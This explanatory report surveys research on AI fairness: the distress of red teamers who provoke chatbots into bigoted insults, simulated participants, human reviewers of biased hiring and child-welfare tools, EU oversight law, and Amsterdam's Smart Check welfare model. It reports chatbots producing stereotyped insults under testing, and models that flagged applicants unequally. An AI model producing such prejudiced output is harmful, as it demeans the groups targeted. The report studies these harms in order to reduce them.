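The increases in distress and negative mood are large. The fall in esteem for the group was only just statistically significant, and would not be after a standard correction for testing six measures. Kim, Lim and colleagues suggest that individual self-esteem held steady because participants protected themselves, for instance by treating their pain as a contribution to others. That may be right, but the study could easily have missed a small fall, because reliably detecting a change of 0.27 would take more than 100 people.

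In interviews, several participants took the insults as evidence of what other people secretly think. One said of the chatbot's answers, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Another was angry at having succeeded so well. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that the future might not turn out well.

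Most participants nevertheless valued the experience and would do it again, and 14 thought 45 minutes was too short. They were proud of having skills an outsider would lack. They also said they had stopped thinking of AI as something that only helps them, and some planned to follow AI legislation or warn others. The researchers describe this as a change from passive users to guardians of AI. The participants may well have felt more powerful, but they gained no control over the chatbots, and the study did not check whether the feeling lasted.

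The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from insults aimed at the participants. Outsiders might also have found 45 minutes of bigotry upsetting, or just tiring. The study also didn't test whether outsiders could have asked such good questions, though the participants were sure they could not. In *STAR*, outsiders did about as well as insiders at provoking the chatbot, but they had detailed instructions and tested for different prejudices.

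### What protects testers

People who review disturbing material for a living can suffer serious harm. Kim, Lim and colleagues cite research that found trauma-like symptoms in moderators who look at child abuse images, at levels comparable to those of emergency workers. There is much less research on red teamers, who have to write offensive material as well as read it. Some of the Korean participants felt guilty about voicing views they hated, or about using other people's bad experiences as material.

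Some protections are simple. Research on image moderation found that showing pictures in greyscale eased the strain on moderators without impairing their judgement, whereas heavy blurring made the risks harder to assess. Rastogi and colleagues hid each image until the rater chose to open it. *STAR* allowed rest breaks, let people opt out of tasks, and paid by the hour so that nobody had a reason to rush.

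The Korean participants could stop at any time and still get full pay, and researchers trained in counselling watched for signs of distress. Afterwards, participants did a breathing exercise and talked about what had happened. The study can't show which of these measures helped, because everyone received the same protection and the last questionnaire came before the breathing exercise and the conversation.

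Kim, Lim and colleagues also recommend teaching testers beforehand why chatbots produce prejudice, so that they don't mistake it for society's judgment. They suggest counting good answers as achievements too. In their own study, a kind answer counted as a failed attack, so participants had to hope for an insult, and some were relieved when their attacks failed.

Testers' pay doesn't always match the burden of the work. The Korean participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. The people who rated images for Rastogi and colleagues received $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour. Wages differ between countries, but drawing on one's own experiences of humiliation seems to deserve at least as much pay as rating images.

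The burden also falls unevenly. Cha pointed out that with personalised chatbots, the people a system serves badly have to do most of the correcting. Hiring testers from stigmatised groups makes this worse unless the work is well paid and voluntary. Screening protects the most vulnerable applicants, but it may also exclude the people a stereotype has hurt most.

### Who gets recruited

Even a project that pays participants well reaches only the people who hear about it. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 participatory AI projects. Researchers usually recruited participants themselves, mostly through organisations, social media and formal events. They tended to recruit a system's users or people who label its data. One project designing a tool for healthcare workers, for instance, did not involve patients. Many projects did not record how they found participants,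 so it is hard to tell whom they missed. The review also cites interviews in which 70% of practitioners said their samples were not inclusive enough.

The studies of testers have similar gaps. The Korean team advertised on one online community for professionals and another for university students, and a regional graduate without an office job might never see either. *STAR* could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as intended. Rastogi and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and included only men and women because they could not otherwise fill every group.

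Covering more kinds of people quickly becomes expensive. The image study recruited 23 to 25 people for each of its 30 groups. Dividing every group into people with and without a disability would have required 60 groups and about 1,400 people, and still would not have distinguished blind raters from Deaf ones. The flexibility of online testing helps some people take part, but a website full of experienced survey-takers is unlikely to include many people who struggle with computers, who may have the most trouble with a benefits office's chatbot.

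### Can a language model stand in for participants?

Simulated participants are tempting because human testers have to be recruited and paid, and the work can distress them. A developer could instead tell a language model to answer as a 50-year-old Black woman and collect a thousand judgements overnight. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) describes similar proposals in psychology, social science and design, and mentions a company that advertises user research "without the users". It concludes that models can complement human participants but not replace them.

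In *The illusion of artificial inclusion*, Agnew and colleagues (2024) accept that simulated participants have some attractions, but think technical weaknesses limit most of these. They object more fundamentally that replacing people defeats the purpose of participation, which is to include people's own perspectives and share power with them. A better model wouldn't solve this. Simulated repair workers, for example, would still lack the power the real ones at Örebro had to hold up the railway's planning system.

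The technical weaknesses are easier to test. Rastogi and colleagues gave a small Google model the same instructions as their human raters. Its scores had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match). When they told it to answer as a member of a particular group, the correlation rose to 0.23, and adding examples of human ratings did not raise it further. The improvement was about the same for every group, so the model may have learned little about any of them, and asking it to answer as a person may have been enough to produce the improvement. Testing it with the wrong group's description would have helped settle this.

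Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of models on offensive text. Models that received only instructions scored about 59% at predicting individual judgements, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, whether or not they were given the rater's background. Giving models the background and having them reason about it raised the correlation with a group's average judgement from 0.27 to 0.30. The correlation with the average of all raters rose much more, from 0.43 to 0.54, but that average is the least useful one to predict for someone who wants to know what a minority would say.

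Neither team tested the strongest current models, which might do considerably better. Human inconsistency also limits how well any model can predict a single rating. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individuals' judgements improved predictions, but a developer has to get those judgements from real people first.

A model may still be poor at finding harms that people have not yet put into words. A model trained only on text from before 1975 would not have learned the phrase "sexual harassment". Carmita Wood didn't know the phrase either, but she could describe her experience to a group of women who recognised it.

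Models can do some of the repetitive work without simulating participants. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that automated tools could explore many combinations of instructions while people choose the risks and judge the difficult cases. The Korean tutor, for example, could have written the scene with the snobbish parent once and had a model try it with a hundred different subjects and neighbourhoods. The tutor would then have needed to read only a sample of the resulting insults.

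## Do human reviewers correct biased recommendations?

Testers and raters judge a system's answers, but a decision reviewer can refuse to act on a recommendation, such as one to investigate a family or reject a job applicant.

Institutions have several reasons to want a person to review automated recommendations. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. A human reviewer can also allow for local circumstances, answer for the decision and give reasons that an applicant can challenge. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

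To correct a biased recommendation on purpose, a reviewer has to notice the bias, know the right answer, and be free to override the recommendation. Noticing bias is hard because one caseworker sees too few cases to tell a 10% error rate from a 15% one. A reviewer who has only the facts the model used may not know the right answer. A reviewer who has to justify every disagreement in writing will probably disagree less often.

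### Three ways to treat advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without questioning it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that would have improved a decision. In selective agreement, people follow advice that fits what they already believe, including their prejudices, and override the rest.

Reviewers can make a fair system unfair by selectively agreeing with its recommendations. Suppose a model flags 100 people in each of two groups, all with equally good reason. A reviewer clears 40 from their own group and 20 from the other, so the office investigates 60 people in the reviewer's group and 80 in the other. An audit of the model alone would miss this disparity. Reviewers do have their own biases, as Amsterdam found among its welfare caseworkers.

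These habits need different remedies. Training that encourages reviewers to trust their own judgement may reduce automation bias, but it also gives a prejudiced reviewer more confidence to override the system's recommendations.

### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants saw a job description and the résumés of five men. Four were equally qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and identify participants who were not paying attention.

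Participants had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Anyone who did not pick the unqualified man had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two.

Each person did this four times, first without AI recommendations and then, in random order, with advice that was even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers simulated the AI but based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked résumés.

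| Advice on high-paid jobs | Chance that white candidates got two of the three places |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Even-handed | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 25% |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 9% |

The widely quoted 90% is the chance that the favoured group got two places when the AI's advice was severely biased and the job was well paid. For low-paid jobs, the chance was about 85%. When the AI's bias was moderate, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the AI did.

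The experiment shows how easily a reviewer can pass a bias on, but the participants had no right answer because they were choosing three of four equally good candidates. It was reasonable for them to follow the AI's recommendation. Doing so can still cause a lot of harm, because employers often face near-ties and a biased system will favor the same group each time. But the experiment can't show whether people would reject a better candidate on the AI's advice. Each participant also saw severe bias only once, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

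Participants chose the unqualified man in 345 of 2,300 rounds, so some may not have read very carefully. Wilson and colleagues discarded those rounds. Doubting the AI didn't fully protect participants from its bias. Those who called the advice poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-paid jobs when the AI was severely biased against those candidates.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status. Employers might use such tests in training to reduce bias, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because none of the direct comparisons behind the 13% figure was statistically significant.

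### Professionals who had been warned

For a larger experiment, European Commission researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make such decisions for a living (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The "applicants" were members of the public who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, a lender entrusted them with money that grew, and they chose how much to give back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire for the addition task or lend money to. The professionals knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

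About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third got grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest got grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic, discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. They followed both loosely, choosing an applicant the AI had graded clearly higher only about 55% of the time. But this modest influence was enough to change who got hired or funded. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI tended to favour men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

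Gaudeul and colleagues report algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This aversion did not protect against discrimination, because reviewers would have had to reject biased recommendations in particular, and the professionals rejected advice from the fair AI as often as advice from the biased one.

The evidence for selective agreement is mixed. The researchers conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched them. But the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as with none. They seem to have already held these prejudices, and the AI does not seem to have strengthened them.

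Financial incentives may also explain why the warning had so little effect. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time than they did by deciding for themselves. Following the generic AI was therefore a profitable way to discriminate, a temptation that a bank could realistically face. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

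The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would help them notice bias.

### Allegheny's call screeners

The best-known evidence that reviewers can help comes from Allegheny County's use of a child welfare screening tool. The families it scored had little say in its design. When someone reports a concern about a child, a caseworker gathers information and recommends whether to investigate. The caseworker then runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20, and a supervisor makes the final decision. In the version used from 2016 to 2018, the highest scores led to an investigation by default. Supervisors could override this if they documented their reasons, and did so for 21% of these children.

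*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared child welfare workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. That policy would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers' decisions produced a gap of 9 points.

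The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Original data: workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
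| Original data: tool alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Corrected data: workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Corrected data: workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Corrected data: tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result still holds, but the corrected figures change what it means. The actual gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool. If the county had let the tool decide alone, which it says it never does, the gap would have been more than twice as large. Workers prevented that larger gap rather than halving one that already existed.

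Comparing the workers with the hypothetical policy also makes them look somewhat better than they should, because in the corrected data the policy would have investigated about 59% of the Black and white children, while the workers investigated 47%. A fairer comparison would keep the number of investigations the same. Still, if the county had investigated only the roughly one quarter of children whose scores triggered an investigation by default, the gap would have been 11.7 points, compared with 7.1 for the workers.

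### Correcting a bias without noticing it

The workers could narrow the racial gap without seeing a pattern across thousands of families. In an invented example, a tool flags 70 of 100 Black families and 50 of 100 white families. In each group, 40 of the flagged families face a serious allegation. A worker who reads the allegations keeps those 40 and clears half of the other flagged families, 15 Black and 5 white. The office then investigates 55 Black families and 45 white ones. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 10, although the worker applied the same rule to everyone.

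Allegheny's staff described something similar when Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021. Several said that the tool didn't properly account for the current allegation and gave too much weight to a family's history with public services. The researchers watched one caseworker handle a family that scored 20, the maximum, largely because of that history. The child was already in custody, so an investigation would have served no purpose, and the caseworker wanted to close the case.

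Five caseworkers said they took into account that people are quicker to report Black families. Others said they ignored race, and a supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Staff also discussed difficult cases across their desks, which may have evened out individual biases.

The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. They may therefore not fully explain what happened in 2016. Until December 2017, a technical fault also caused workers to sometimes see wrong scores. Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores in their analysis, so a worker who appears to have overruled the tool may never have seen the corrected score.

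That fault also created an accidental test, because anyone following the tool blindly would have followed the wrong scores too. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied these decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and Cheng and colleagues take their results as a sign that workers used their discretion to counteract the errors.

A smaller racial gap isn't necessarily fairer, since children in one group may be in more danger. The records don't show whether the smaller gap was fairer here. The tool alone was more accurate than the workers in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%) but less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% to 50.4%). Both comparisons measured accuracy by later reports and foster care placements, while the workers were mostly trying to judge whether a child was safe at the time.

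### An experiment in child protection

Allegheny introduced its tool for everyone at once, so nobody can separate its effect from other changes at the time. A county in Colorado allowed a better comparison by randomly choosing which families' scores to show and which to hide. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) followed 4,681 children there from November 2020.

The county's tool predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, mostly from the household's past contact with child protection services. It did not use the new allegation. Teams of about five workers discussed each report, looked up the family's records, and decided together whether to investigate. They could consult the score for families in the half of the experiment where scores were available, and did so in at least 73% of cases.

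Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but a combined measure of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, met it. Teams that could see the score investigated different families, but not more families overall or more of those with high scores. Their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often, so the score may have let them spend less time on the family's history and more on the new allegation.

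The findings on inequality are promising but much less certain. Without the score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. These differences were at least 50% smaller when teams had the score, but the change was not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills attribute to an error in how a statistical command worked.

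Teams without the score were also 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children whom the tool rated as low risk than other children with the same rating. This gap nearly disappeared when teams could see the score, so in this case seeing the score seems to have corrected the teams' decisions. But the study included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

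Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together did better than either alone. They tested people with and without the algorithm in an experiment, but had to simulate the algorithm alone because the law did not allow the county to let a score decide. If the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own. The racial and economic gaps in investigations were smallest when workers had the score, although some of these estimates are imprecise. Because the algorithm-only results are simulated, the study gives weaker evidence about adding human review to an automated process than about adding an algorithm to a human one, for which its evidence is strong.

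Other Colorado workers barely used their scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of Douglas County team meetings about 207 reports. Teams could see scores for only some of the reports. The researchers found only two cases where a high score changed a decision. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they said the tool relied too much on the past and didn't account for context.

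This is a less flattering explanation for the Allegheny result. Workers can limit a tool's bias by mostly ignoring it, but the agency might then question whether the tool is useful. Workers may also be right about the tool's limits and still agree with it selectively. Selective agreement protects a family from a bad score when the worker's judgement is good, but it allows the worker's own prejudice to affect the decision when that judgement is poor.

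### Why the results differ

The four main studies put reviewers in very different positions.

| | Washington hiring | Commission hiring and lending | Allegheny call screening | Colorado experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Online participants, many with little hiring experience | Professionals in human resources and banking | Trained caseworkers and supervisors | Teams of about five social workers |
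| Information the AI lacked | None that separated the four main candidates | None beyond what the generic AI used | Details of the allegation | Details of the allegation |
| Time | Four minutes for five résumés | 12 quick choices between pairs | Enough to ask questions and consult colleagues | A group discussion, over 15 minutes in a quarter of cases |
| Freedom to disagree | Full | Full, but following the AI usually paid better | Full for most cases, with written reasons for overriding the highest scores | Full |

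Extra information seems the most likely explanation for the difference. The child welfare workers could read an allegation that the tool had not properly taken into account, while participants in the two hiring experiments had little other information to check the AI's recommendation against. But the child welfare workers also had more time and more colleagues, and their decisions affected real children. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed.

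The studies weaken some simpler explanations of when reviewers correct bias. Having a relevant job isn't enough, since the Commission's professionals passed on the AI's bias, though their banking experience was of limited use in predicting how a stranger would play a game. Freedom to disagree isn't enough either, because every group had a good deal of it, including those that corrected little or no bias. Cheng and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail hearings, where judges departed from a risk tool's recommendations in ways that left larger racial gaps than either the tool's advice or the judges' earlier decisions. The doctors who used the American health score had expertise and their patients' records, but they corrected very little of its bias.

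Experience may affect how closely people follow a tool without affecting racial gaps. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. It found no evidence that the effect of experience differed by the child's race. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an agency may lose some of its ability to question a tool as experienced staff retire.

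Review time is probably the easiest condition for an employer to cut. University of Michigan professor Ben Green has pointed out that people who oversee algorithms often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). An office that buys a tool to save money will be tempted to give each reviewer more files, and a reviewer with 30 seconds per file can't read an allegation properly.

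A useful experiment would give the same reviewers biased advice on similar cases. Half the cases would include information the model lacks, and half would have a strict time limit. The cases would also need known right answers, which the Washington experiment did not have. Researchers could then tell whether people correct the bias because they know more or only because they have time to think.

### What European law asks of overseers

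Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and in deciding who gets credit or public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what they can and can't do, interpret their output, and watch for faults. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a recommendation, and to stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should be able to remain aware of. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

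These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them to December 2027. They start in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The law protects reviewers' freedom to disagree fairly well and tries to help them notice problems, but the Commission's own experiment suggests that awareness may not help much. Its professionals knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and they could reject every recommendation, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Article 14 does less to help reviewers who don't know the right answer. A bank could train its staff and let them override the model, but still give them no information that the model hasn't already used.

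The article also doesn't set a standard for how many biased recommendations a reviewer should catch. The delay gives companies time to measure how many their reviewers do catch. They could compare decisions made with and without the AI's advice, as the Commission's researchers did, and check whether reviewers' overrides favour one group.

### Green's objection

Green (2021) argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. If people can't reliably correct an algorithm, adding a reviewer makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. It also helps vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. The vendor can say its product only gives advice, and the agency can blame the employee who accepted that advice, even though the employee may have had two minutes to review it and no way of knowing it was wrong.

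Green would move the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. Oakland has a similar rule for surveillance technology, but Green's proposal also requires evidence about the reviewers.

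Defenders of human review can reply that Green's pessimism about reviewers is too general. Cheng and colleagues present Allegheny as a counterexample and warn against broad conclusions about how people and algorithms work together. A family with a misleadingly high score is better off if someone reads the allegation before sending an investigator. Using the tool without reviewers would have made Allegheny's racial gap much larger.

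This is a good argument for keeping the reviewer once an agency has a tool, but it doesn't answer Green's question about whether the agency should have the tool. In the corrected data, Allegheny's racial gap was nearly the same before and after the tool was introduced. An official could cite the workers' success in limiting the tool's effect as a reason to trust it, which is the kind of reassurance Green objects to. Colorado's experiment gives a better answer because it compared how workers did with and without the score, and they apparently did better with it on children's injuries.

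Green's demand for evidence is also easier to meet than it may seem. Allegheny's technical fault showed by accident how workers respond to wrong scores. An agency could test this deliberately by changing some of the scores in closed cases, asking reviewers to decide those cases again, and counting how many of the altered scores they catch for each group of families.

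## What each method found in Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed and tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Benefit recipients commented on the design, outside experts reviewed it, investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, and analysts compared its errors across groups. The methods can therefore be compared on one system, although the city used them at different stages.

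The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam tried to avoid a repeat. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

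### How Smart Check worked

Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic group. They chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see which inputs had raised a score.

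Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an employee there first checked whether the application needed investigating, a second employee investigated it, and someone in another department made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

The model learned from the results of 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives two reasons to doubt these labels. First, city employees had made the judgements, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If employees had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the model would have learned to do the same. Second, the people in the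 data had already come under suspicion. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients in practice, so the model was trained on many suspicious cases and very few ordinary ones.

### The Participation Council's call to stop

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city on welfare. City employees first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" recalls Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s.

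Two more meetings led the developers to cut the number of inputs to the model and remove some that might introduce bias, including age. The members were still not persuaded, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project.

*Slimme Check* (the project's Dutch name), the city's 2024 account on Openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's objections. The council thought it was discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of fraud. It objected to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control, and considered processing everyone's personal data disproportionate for finding a small number of irregular applications. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. That seems plausible, because caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and, by the city's figures, more than half of the investigations of applications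 found nothing wrong.

City officials used the same figures to argue for the model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said an investigation that finds nothing may mean the city has "wrongly harassed people". Better screening would spare some of them. The council wanted less suspicion of applicants in general. Its members thought the real problems were benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for documents, and the city's distrust of claimants, none of which a more accurate model would help with.

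Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have approved Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion in that group". This may be true of some members, but the argument about proportionality doesn't depend on emotion.

The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. Like the agencies caught in the legibility trap, Amsterdam could act more easily on a complaint about an input than on a demand to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel*, a city guide to participation methods, later described the council's contribution as "valuable input" without mentioning that the council had wanted the project stopped.

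### What the first tests found

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. This form of human-in-the-loop testing gave analysts the error counts they needed to compare groups.

In the May 2022 results, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. These differences appeared even though nationality and gender had been left out of the model's inputs.

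Lighthouse Reports gives more detailed figures for the first model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rightly or wrongly | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

As in the invented welfare office, the group that was worse off on the other measures had the lower false discovery rate. Honest applicants who weren't Dutch were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as honest Dutch applicants, but someone who looked only at the flagged files might have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

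The percentages in the table probably show how the model performed on past investigations, not on ordinary applicants. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group with nothing wrong, which is 40% for non-Dutch people and 53% for Dutch people. The other 60% and 47% would have deserved an investigation. Those shares are close to the proportion in the training data and far above the roughly 3% the council mentioned.

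The city decided to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly and thought the false discovery rate put too much weight on efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it doesn't protect honest people equally when they make up a smaller share of one group than of another. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group in this data, it would have passed the city's test, but an honest non-Dutch person would have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for an honest Dutch person.

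### Reweighting the data

The developers knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, so they turned to reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others during training. Among people labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among people whose applications were fine, they did the opposite.

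An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose the training data contains 100 people from each group, and past investigators found fault with 60 of the non-Western and 40 of the Western people. A common formula for the weight of each case is

weight = (share of all cases in that group × share of all cases with that label) / share of all cases with both

The weight for a non-Western person with a fault is (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.3, or about 0.83. For a Western person with a fault, it is (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2, or 1.25. The 60 non-Western cases now count as 50, and so do the 40 Western cases. Nationality no longer predicts the label, so inferring it from a person's other details no longer helps the model predict the label.

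It appeared to work. In new tests, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same, and in the city's internal testing the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city published the project on the Algorithm Register, where it claimed the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

Reweighting improved the results on the city's chosen measure but made other disparities worse. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch people grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city said it had not checked whether applicants had children.

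Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, had warned of something like this. After seeing the plan in February 2023, he wrote to officials that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. The groups could be divided further indefinitely. He also questioned whether a city should use past data to judge people's future behaviour at all, and later called the project "fundamentally a bad idea".

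### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city says it started in April.

The bias reappeared in reverse, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than the old process, although it was meant to send fewer. The chance that an investigation was justified barely changed.

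Openresearch.amsterdam reports instead that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it used error counts that the city supplied, whereas the city's own account gives no figures. If investigations rose and the share that were justified stayed about the same, more people must have been investigated without justification. The sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If caseworkers didn't, any comparison with them relies on older figures.

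The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which more than half the cases deserved investigation, which made its cut-off too low for ordinary applicants. Judging from the table of early results, the first model caught about 44% of Dutch people whose applications had real problems. If 30 of 1,000 ordinary Dutch applicants had a problem, it would then have rightly flagged about 13 people and wrongly flagged about 250. The live model probably did better, since ordinary applications look less suspicious than the ones caseworkers had picked out. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved the problem of excess flags.

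The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and the city's word "inconclusive" may fairly describe the evidence that it was real. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 120 men and, at a rate 22% higher, about 146 women. A model that treated men and women equally would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time by chance. Detecting such a gap reliably would take about 2,000 men and 2,000 women.

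De Koning and others on the team wanted more time, perhaps 12 months. At the pilot's pace, that would probably have brought in enough applications to settle the question, but some applicants would have faced investigations they did not deserve. De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say "this is not discriminating".

In early November, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown it was needed. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias". The city council agreed in April 2024 not to develop the model further. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

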